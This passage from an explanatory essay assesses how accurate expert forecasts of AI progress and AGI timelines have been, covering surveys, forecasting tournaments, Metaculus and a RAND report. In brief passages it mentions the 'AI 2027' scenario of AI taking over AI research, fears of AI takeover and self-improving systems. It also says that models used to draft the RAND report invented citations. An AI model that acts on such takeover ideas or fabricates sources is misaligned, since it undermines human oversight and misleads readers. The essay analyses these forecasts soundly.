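This agreement is only weak evidence that they agree about AI, because their growth forecasts depend so little on how fast AI progresses. If rapid progress adds about one percentage point to growth, raising its probability from 10% to 20% raises expected growth by only about 0.1 points. Karger and colleagues found that most of the long-run disagreement about the economy came from different views of how highly capable AI would affect it, not of how soon such AI would arrive. They didn't ask for an AGI date, so their survey can't confirm LEAP's date of 2050.

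## How accurate have the forecasts been so far?

The main surveys' 50% dates for AGI are all still in the future, so nobody can check them yet. Only some of the 10% dates have passed. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave their weaker version of HLMI a 10% chance by 2022. Grace and colleagues reported a 10% date of 2025 for the stricter version in the 2016 AI Impacts survey. Machines can't yet carry out most human professions, let alone every task.

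That is only weak evidence against either group, because events with a 10% chance should fail to happen nine times out of ten. Suppose Ana gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2022 and Ben gave it 1%. Ana thought it 90% likely that HLMI wouldn't arrive by then and Ben thought it 99% likely, so its absence favours Ben's forecast by a factor of only 1.1. Its arrival would have favoured Ana's by a factor of ten.

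Ana should still adjust her later forecasts a little. Suppose she originally gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2022 and a 50% chance by 2040. Now that 2022 has passed without HLMI, 40 of the remaining 90 points fall between then and 2040. Her chance of HLMI by 2040 should now be about 44%, unless she has since learned something that makes her more optimistic.

Forecasts of smaller achievements are much more useful for judging accuracy, because many of them have come due.

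### Scoring a set of forecasts

The usual measure for yes-or-no forecasts is the Brier score, which is the average of the squared errors that LEAP uses for its prizes:

B = (1/N) Σ (qᵢ − xᵢ)²

As before, q is the forecast, x is 1 or 0, and lower scores are better.

Suppose a researcher gave three tasks a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of being feasible by a certain date, and AI managed the first and the last. Her squared errors are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.81. Their average, her Brier score, is 0.36, mostly because of the task she thought unlikely. She would have scored better by answering 50% every time (0.25) or, on average, by choosing probabilities at random (0.33).

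### The tasks from 2016

Levermore (2023), of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, scored the forecasts for the 32 tasks in the 2016 AI Impacts survey. He used the median answers from the fixed-probabilities format and judged for himself which tasks AI had publicly achieved by February 2023. Because a "feasible" task could still take a lab a year to achieve, he scored respondents on what they had expected within 5.5 years instead of the 6.5 that had passed.

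He judged that AI had achieved 10 of the tasks, and estimated that the respondents had expected about 9. Their Brier score was 0.21. (Another version of the analysis, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, gives 0.19, but the judgements in his table produce 0.21.) The score worsened to about 0.27 when he multiplied all the expected waits by 1.5, and to 0.29 when he divided them by 1.5. He concluded that the experts had done fairly well.

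That is a little generous, because someone who knew nothing about the individual tasks but expected AI to achieve 9 of the 32 could have given each a 28% chance and scored 0.22. The respondents' views on which tasks were easier therefore improved their score very little. Levermore suspected that rounding most of their forecasts down to 10% or 50% was unfair to them. But drawing straight lines between their answers instead also gives 0.22, so the rounding doesn't explain why they did so little better.

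The respondents got the total about right, but only because two kinds of error cancelled out. Their median answers gave eight tasks at least an even chance, and AI achieved four of those, failing at folding laundry and three kinds of computer game. They gave the other 24 tasks less than an even chance, and AI achieved six of them, including transcribing speech, writing simple Python code and answering open-ended questions. Levermore notes that AI had advanced faster than expected in text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics.

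His count also depends on difficult judgements, since nobody officially decides whether a task is "feasible". He was 90% confident that between 7 and 15 tasks had been achieved. If the true number was 15, the respondents were clearly too pessimistic.

One disputed task is writing a history essay that would get high grades in a high-school class and pass plagiarism detectors. In February 2023, three months after ChatGPT came out, Levermore judged that AI couldn't yet do this. By contrast, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the dangers of AI, uses the essay as an example of how badly experts underestimated AI. In mid-2022, just months before ChatGPT's release, experts had said that AI was years away from writing such an essay.

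### Eight tasks and their dates

The table compares eight forecasts with what has happened. The dates come from the 2016 survey unless marked otherwise, and the verdicts for February 2023 are Levermore's.

| Task | 50% date | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beating the best humans at new levels of Angry Birds | 2019 | Not achieved by February 2023 | Late |
| Folding laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | Not achieved by February 2023 | Late |
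| Answering simple factual questions better than an expert, using the web | 2023 | Achieved by February 2023 | On time or early |
| Transcribing accented speech in a noisy place | 2024 | Achieved by February 2023 | Early |
| Writing simple Python code | 2024 | Achieved by February 2023 | Early |
| Writing a good high-school history essay | 2026 | Disputed for February 2023 | Probably early |
| Fine-tuning a language model | 2028 (2023 survey) | 80% success on three-hour software tasks in May 2026 | Probably early |
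| Matching the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050; by 2033 in the 2023 survey | Gold-medal standard at another contest in July 2025 | Probably early |

The two late results stand even if AI has mastered both tasks since February 2023, because the 50% dates had already passed.

The evidence for the last two rows is indirect. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Olympiad is for school pupils, whereas the Putnam is for university students. Entrants can also win gold without coming first, and the survey question is about AI matching the best human entrants. But the 2016 respondents expected AI to take until about 2050 to do that, and it would be very surprising if it took nearly that long.

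The evidence on fine-tuning comes from METR's software tests, in which an AI system completed 80% of tasks that take a human expert about three hours. Such a system can probably download an existing model and train it to do better on a chosen test. However, METR's figure comes from a range of tasks, and the system could do worse on this one.

It will be harder to decide when AI can do some of the more distant tasks. One is proving publishable theorems, which had a 50% date of 2059 in the 2016 survey and 2045 in the 2023 survey. The description requires AI to do this "routinely and autonomously" and to come up with the theorems itself. One published proof wouldn't be enough, and the survey doesn't specify how many it would take.

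Anyone who scores the 2023 survey now will also find far more early results than late ones, whether or not the respondents were too pessimistic. They expected AI to write a publishable machine learning paper by 2042 and to wire a house by 2040. An early success can be counted immediately, but a late one can't be counted as late until those dates pass, which is well over a decade away. The 2016 survey is a fairer test because more of its dates have passed. Its respondents expected 20 of the 32 tasks within ten years, and that period ended in mid-2026. The fixed-years answers can now be scored too. Levermore had to leave them out because their first date was ten years ahead.

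Later surveys haven't always been more accurate. In 2016, respondents gave AI an even chance of answering simple factual questions better than an expert by 2023, which turned out to be about right. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, respondents in mid-2022 still thought this would take years. Many of them may not have known what the best systems could already do. The curves fitted to respondents' answers also start at 0% on the day of the survey, so even a task that AI can already do gets a 50% date in the future.

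### The tournament of 2022

The XPT, LEAP's predecessor, provides a cleaner test because its questions had agreed rules for deciding what happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (September 2025) scored 38 questions, out of 172 in total, that events had settled by mid-2025.

Four of the 38 concerned AI's performance on well-known tests. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, MMLU of multiple-choice exam questions in dozens of subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long texts. The last question asked when AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, lists the average probability that each group gave to what actually happened:

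| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These percentages presumably give the chance of progress at least as fast as what happened. If so, a group with well-judged forecasts should average about 50% over many questions, because progress would be faster than its middle forecast about half the time. Both groups were well below 50%, so they expected AI to improve more slowly than it did.

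Four results are not many, though, and they are related, because a better language model tends to do better on all of these tests. If the questions were unrelated, a group with well-judged forecasts would average as low as the experts' 24.6% about 4% of the time, and as low as the superforecasters' 9.7% about 0.1% of the time. If the results always moved together, the four questions would amount to one, and those chances would rise to about 25% and 10%. The true chances are somewhere in between. The evidence that the superforecasters were too pessimistic is fairly strong, but the experts may only have been unlucky.

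The experts' more accurate forecasts about AI may reflect optimism about technology rather than a better understanding of AI. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts did worse. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Experts expected more progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology. Different experts answered the two sets of questions, but people may generally be optimistic about the technology they work on.

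Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that experts have underestimated AI progress even more than forecasters have, the opposite of what happened on these four tests. Which group is more accurate seems to depend on the people and questions a study includes.

Both groups did much better than educated members of the public, whose average score would have put them around the 3rd percentile of tournament participants. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules: assume that nothing will change, or extend the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits these rules. Assuming no change would have been a poor way to forecast AI test scores, which rose even faster than participants expected.

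The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, which supports the surveys' practice of reporting a group's combined forecast instead of relying on a few prominent people. There was weak evidence that the median was more accurate than assuming no change, but it was no more accurate than extending the trend. A median also can't correct an error that most of the group shares, and most participants underestimated AI.

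### LEAP's early results

LEAP's panelists made their forecasts after ChatGPT and several years of rapid progress, so they could learn from earlier mistakes. In a survey that ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, they predicted AI's best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test based on programming contests. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 33%, reaching the 2030 forecast about five years early.

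The problems on the test change over time, so a later model could score below 33% on a harder set. A lower score wouldn't make the experts' forecast for 2026 more accurate, because the institute will count the best score and has said that the result will be at least 33%.

But the score may exaggerate how much AI improved. A reader of the institute's announcement pointed out that the set had only 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. When the survey was written, the four best models had each solved one, but not all the same one, so together they had solved three. By that measure, GPT-5.2 solved only two more than the earlier models combined.

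With only 15 problems, luck also affects the score. The median expert's forecast of 14% is about two problems. A model with a 14% chance of solving each problem would get five or more right about one time in 20. The chance that at least one model scores that high by luck is greater, because the question asks for the best score by any model and several companies release new models every year. The experts still underestimated the recorded score by a wide margin, but they may have been less wrong about AI's underlying ability.

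The other early result concerns the length of software tasks that AI can complete with 80% success, as measured by METR. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public.

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The public's forecast for December had already been exceeded, and the other two were within half an hour of the new record. (Anyone who answered in the last three days could have seen the result first.)

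This question won't be settled until the year ends, but the forecasts already look low. Even if the record doubled only once a year from that point, it would pass 3.4 hours in about seven weeks and reach almost 5 hours by the end of December. The experts' forecast would be accurate only if progress nearly stopped for more than seven months.

The experts seem to have expected such a slowdown in the longer term. They gave an even chance that AI would complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2030. Combined with their forecast for 2026, this means that the record would more than double in eight months and then take about four years to more than double again. Each figure is a separate median, so individual panelists may not have held both views. Superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts on this milestone, giving 2028.

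### From test scores to AGI dates

Past predictions of AGI itself, unlike those about tests, suggest that it may come later than experts expect. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. Over a third placed its arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The experts' dates looked much like those of non-experts and those of earlier predictions that had already failed.

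Every prediction in Armstrong and Sotala's collection whose date has passed was too early. About 18 of the 62 answers to Michie's 1973 poll were also too early, since they put human-level machine intelligence less than 50 years away. The people in the collection had chosen to make public predictions, so they were probably bolder than a typical survey respondent. And until AGI exists, a prediction can only fail by being too early. The old failures therefore don't prove that today's dates are too early, but they do show that experts don't always underestimate AI.

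Correcting the HLMI date for past errors would also require choosing which errors to use. Respondents in 2016 expected AI to take 34 years to achieve the Putnam task. It took about nine if AI had done it by July 2025. Shortening their 45-year forecast for HLMI in the same proportion would move the date from 2061 to 2028. But they expected laundry folding to take 5.6 years, and AI still couldn't do it after 6.7. Lengthening the HLMI forecast in that proportion would move the date to 2070 or later.

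HLMI requires both abilities and many others, so its date depends on whichever comes last. Contest mathematics and coding are also easier for AI to improve at, because a developer can check answers automatically and test a new system on thousands of problems in a day. A robot that folds shirts has to handle each one physically, and much of what workers do, such as calming an angry customer, has no answer key. Early results on MATH and LiveCodeBench Pro are good evidence that experts will underestimate AI progress on the next test of the same kind, but much weaker evidence about when machines will be able to do everything else.

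AI results in coding and mathematics have some bearing on when AGI will arrive, because AI that becomes very good at both could speed up research on the tasks that are still too hard for it, including robotics. Anyone who expects this should move their AGI date earlier after seeing such results, while someone who thinks robotics needs decades of physical trials should move it much less.

Ideally, researchers would give more weight to long-term forecasts from the people whose short-term forecasts were most accurate. In the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant relationship between participants' short-term accuracy and how worried they were about catastrophes by 2100. That analysis covered risks rather than AGI dates, and with only 38 settled questions, it could have missed a weak relationship.

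The next XPT questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and AI experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts' forecast by a factor of nine, while a no would favour the superforecasters' by a factor of less than 1.1.

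## How much weight does expert opinion on AGI deserve?

The 2042 date from the latest AI Impacts survey is evidence of when AI researchers expected HLMI to arrive. People also use it as evidence of when HLMI will arrive, which is a much stronger claim. Most objections to the surveys apply only to the stronger claim, but some apply to both.

### Building AI and forecasting it

Expertise in AI research may not be enough to predict when AGI will arrive, since the date doesn't depend on research alone. Similarly, someone who designs batteries may have no idea how many electric cars people will buy in 2040. AI researchers have also never been able to check one of their own AGI forecasts against the outcome and learn from it.

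Research on forecasting supports this worry. Sarma and colleagues cite *Superforecasting* (2015), by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, for the finding that the combined forecasts of skilled generalists can match or beat those of experts on well-specified questions. Émile Torres, of Case Western Reserve University, says that polls of AI experts "don't have a good track record" of predicting breakthroughs, according to the news site Breezy Scroll.

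The best defense of relying on expert opinion is that nobody has found a better group to ask. Tetlock's superforecasters, who are generalists, do well on precise questions, but Sarma and colleagues warn that skill at short-term questions may not carry over to an unprecedented event. Superforecasters also did worse than experts on the four questions about AI tests in the 2022 tournament. Asking them instead would hardly change the AGI date, since in LEAP's spring 2026 survey they said 2047 and the experts said 2050.

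Favoring the forecasters with the best recent records doesn't help much either. Epoch AI looked at how well forecasters had predicted AI progress in 2025. Those who expected HLMI after 2030 were slightly more accurate than those who expected it by 2030, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Two people can agree about next year's AI test scores and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, because they disagree about what high scores lead to.

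So the objection is correct, and it is a good reason to trust the surveys less, though not to trust anyone else more.

### Answers that depend on the question

In 2023, researchers put the 50% date for HLMI at 2040 when asked to name years and at 2057 when asked to name probabilities, and both dates can't be their settled belief. This is a problem even if the surveys are used only as evidence of what researchers think, because some respondents may have had no date in mind until someone asked.

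But a vague belief can still be informative. A traveller might guess that a suitcase weighs 15 kilograms or 20, depending on how she is asked, but she won't say 2 or 200. In the 2023 survey, respondents' average estimate of the chance that machines could do all human work within 20 years ranged from 12% to just over half, depending on the question, and even 12% is too high for a government to ignore.

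In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace lists inconsistent answers first among the survey's most serious weaknesses. Her remedy is to ask in several ways and combine the results. This works if one format gives dates that are too early and the other gives dates that are too late. If both are wrong in the same direction, the average is too, and nobody knows which is the case.

### What averaging can fix

If one expert predicts that HLMI will arrive in 2035 and another predicts 2085, at least one of them must be wrong by 25 years or more. Surveyed experts do disagree widely. Sarma and colleagues point out that a quarter of LEAP's experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30% or less.

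Grace accepts that individual experts must be fairly inaccurate. She replies in the AI Impacts FAQ that this "says nothing about whether as a group their aggregate judgments are good". A simple identity shows why:

(error of the average)² = average of (individual errors)² − variance of the forecasts

The average of the three dates is 2055. If HLMI arrives in 2060, the squared errors of the dates are 625, 225 and 625, which average about 492. Subtracting the variance of the dates, about 467, leaves 25, which is the squared error of the 2055 average, since it is 5 years off. The squared error of the average date can never be larger than the average squared error of the individual dates, and the gap between the two grows as the dates spread further apart.

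The average can still be inaccurate. If HLMI arrives in 2030, the average is off by 25 years, while Ana is off by 5 and Ben by 15. The average is close to the truth only if errors in one direction roughly cancel errors in the other.

Statisticians can say how much cancelling to expect. Suppose all N forecasters share a bias of b years, their individual errors have a standard deviation of σ, and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ. The expected squared error of their average is

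b² + σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

Adding respondents reduces only the part of the error that they don't share. Suppose a survey has 1,600 forecasters, about as many as in the 2024 survey, with no shared bias and a σ of 30 years. If their errors are independent (ρ = 0), the average will typically be wrong by about nine months. If ρ is 0.25, it will typically be wrong by 15 years, and an average of only 16 forecasters would be nearly as accurate, with a typical error of 16 years.

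AI researchers' forecasts are almost certainly far from independent, because they read the same papers, try the same models and answer the same questionnaire. Their date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier in fourteen months, most likely because the same events impressed many of them at once. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast beat the typical participant's but still underestimated how well AI would do on tests. It makes sense to trust the group's date over that of any one prominent expert, but the number of respondents is no reason to think the date is right to within ten years.

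### What AI Impacts claims for its surveys

Grace writes in the AI Impacts FAQ that there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable. She recommends treating them as rough estimates, and says the right response is often to study the issue urgently and more thoroughly, rather than to base policy on the exact numbers. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* quotes the 2023 survey's researchers as saying that expert predictions are not "a reliable guide to objective truth" but can be "one important piece of the puzzle".

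Her main defence is that the surveys show what researchers believe, even if the forecasts are wrong. They are useful for that purpose even when respondents disagree, since the disagreement refutes any claim that the experts agree. A misleading question or an untypical group of respondents, however, can spoil a survey of opinion.

Her argument that policy rests on some guess anyway is a good reason to look at the surveys, but it doesn't settle how far to trust them, and a minister can consult other forecasts too. The argument works best against plans that depend on one view of the future. A minister whose plan makes sense only if HLMI is at least fifty years away should be able to explain why she knows better than most of the researchers who forecast it.

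### The cost of late results

The surveys are much less useful when the results come out late. Grace and colleagues posted the 2023 results about ten weeks after that survey closed, but the 2024 results took 21 months.

In July 2025, AlexChalk asked an online forum for more recent surveys of AI researchers (*AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, 2025). Grace replied two days later that the 2024 results should be out soon, but they took another fourteen months. She wrote in the FAQ that she didn't wait for academic journals because such results are "much more interesting sooner than later".

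Because of the delay, Sarma and colleagues, writing for American policymakers in early 2026, described the 2023 survey as the most recent large one and quoted its HLMI date of 2047. By then, AI Impacts had held newer answers that pointed to 2042 for more than a year.

The 2042 date is good evidence of what researchers thought in December 2024 but weak evidence of what they think now, because opinion has probably moved again since. The HLMI date moved five years earlier in the fourteen months before the 2024 survey. At the same pace, it would have moved another seven or eight years by the time the results appeared, to about 2034. That is only an illustration, and LEAP's experts raised their average estimate of AI's impact only slightly over nine months. Still, the delay before publication could easily have introduced a larger error than chance did.

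### Forecasts from other sources

Metaculus, a website that scores its users' forecasts, is more up to date because people can revise their answers at any time. Sarma and colleagues report that its median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Its forecasts have been well calibrated on settled questions (things its users called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time), but that record can't include AGI.

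Real-money prediction markets have another problem with distant dates, because a bet ties up the money until the question is settled. Suppose a contract pays $100 if AGI exists in 2045. An investor who could earn 5% a year elsewhere should pay no more than about $40 for it today, even if she is certain of winning. A reader who took that price as a probability would wrongly infer that traders saw only a 40% chance of AGI by then.

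Some of the earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and improves very quickly. The project's executive director, Daniel Kokotajlo, says in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) that the intelligence explosion now seems likely to happen in 2027 "after all". The article adds that even most people who worry about an AI takeover think such extreme risks are a few years away.

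The magazine describes a METR report of 5 November 2026 as the most influential new evidence. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the AI company Anthropic. They concluded that development there, as measured by well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic redacted the most important data, which it called proprietary, so outsiders can't check the conclusion. Doubling the speed also wouldn't bring AGI close by itself. It would cut sixteen years of work to eight, and the wait would be much shorter than eight years only if development kept speeding up.

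Company leaders also tend to give early dates. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in October 2024 that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026. According to Sarma and colleagues, he predicted in January 2026 that models would reach the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years. But Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in October 2024 that human-level AI would take several years if not a decade, and possibly much longer.

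| Forecaster | Milestone | Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts respondents | HLMI: every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | December 2024 | 2042 |
| LEAP experts | Panel agrees that AI outperforms top professionals in non-physical jobs, assuming this happens before 2100 | April–May 2026 | 2050 |
| Cybernews respondents | A wide range of intellectual tasks, at the level of a well-trained human | October 2026 | 2029–2031 |
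| Metaculus users | AGI by the site's own criteria, which are easier to meet than many definitions | Early 2026 | About 2033 |
| Updated computing-power models | Developers have enough computing power to match estimates of the brain's | 2025 | Around 2030 |
| Amodei | Nobel-laureate level in several fields | January 2026 | 2027–2028 |
| Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion | November 2026 | 2027 |

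The first four rows are medians or 50% dates, and the fifth is a central estimate. Amodei and Kokotajlo didn't attach probabilities to these statements.

### Different definitions or different people?

The Metaculus date is nine years earlier than the AI Impacts date, and different definitions alone could explain the gap. Sarma and colleagues note that a forecasting site has to choose a milestone that somebody can verify, which is usually narrower and easier to reach than AGI in the broad sense. When Cybernews gave researchers a loose definition, their median date was even earlier than that of Metaculus.

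But self-selection could also explain the whole gap. People who spend their free time forecasting AI may resemble those who attend AGI conferences, and in 2018 those attendees expected a wait about half as long as other researchers did. Halving the 18-year wait in the 2024 survey gives 2033, which matches the Metaculus date. The Metaculus forecast is also more than a year newer, which is a third possible cause. All three would push in the same direction, so we can't tell from the dates how much each one contributes.

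Kokotajlo's 2027 forecast is harder to explain by differences in definition. An intelligence explosion requires AI that can do AI research, but not AI that can wire a house, so it could come before HLMI. Some researchers hold views close to his on this milestone. Playtech reports that 26.2% of the Cybernews respondents thought AI could already improve itself and another 21.4% expected this within two years. However, the poll's description was fairly undemanding, requiring a system that helps build a better version of itself, which can then continue the process with little human involvement.

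Someone who expects an intelligence explosion in 2027 would presumably also expect HLMI soon afterwards, not fifteen years later, so the disagreement here seems to be real. The researchers Field and colleagues interviewed agreed that AI could come to improve itself repeatedly, but disagreed about when.

Self-selection is strongest among company founders and campaigners. People who think AGI is fifty years away rarely start companies to build it or organisations to warn about it. Company leaders also have a financial interest in predicting early dates, because such predictions can attract investors and staff. But they see unreleased models before anyone else, so their opinions deserve more weight on what AI can do today than on when AGI will arrive.

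The largest technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, which Sarma and colleagues treat as an implicit but limited forecast. The companies that spend the most often make the boldest predictions, so their spending doesn't independently confirm their statements. A company may also invest because it fears that a rival will build AGI first, even if it thinks AGI is unlikely to come soon.

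### RAND's assessment

The RAND report by Sarma and colleagues is the broadest recent comparison of these methods, though it doesn't name a best one. It credits surveys with drawing on direct knowledge of the technology and showing the range of opinion in the field. Its main criticism is that experts have no track record on AGI, so it's hard to know whether their probabilities are well judged.

The report gives more weight to the fact that surveys, forecasting sites and computing-power models have all moved towards earlier dates. It calls these methods independent and says that their agreement strengthens the signal. This overstates the case, because the people behind all of them saw the same AI models come out and read each other's forecasts. The report also cites an "independent" European assessment that AGI could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040 or earlier, but RAND published that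 assessment too, and it reviewed the same evidence.

Sarma and colleagues used language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to draft most of the RAND report, directing the work and revising the text. When they checked the drafts, they found invented citations, outdated facts and confused concepts. At least one confusion, over the two definitions of HLMI, remained in the published report, although human writers make that mistake too. They saw no sign that the models' errors biased the analysis in a particular direction. Still, they recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, which include the three companies whose models they used.

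Sarma and colleagues mainly advise governments to prepare for early AGI without first agreeing on how likely it is, as military planners do for a conflict over Taiwan. They also want forecasters to ask how AGI's arrival date would change under different policies. The AI Impacts surveys can't show this, because respondents give a single forecast that assumes no major disruption to science.

They suggest that governments choose in advance which developments would make them rethink their plans, such as AI completing weeks-long software projects by itself or doing more than half of AI research. A government that watches for such signs doesn't need an accurate date for AGI, but it does need data on those developments. AI companies hold the best figures on how much research AI is doing, and Anthropic withheld the most important evidence in the METR report.
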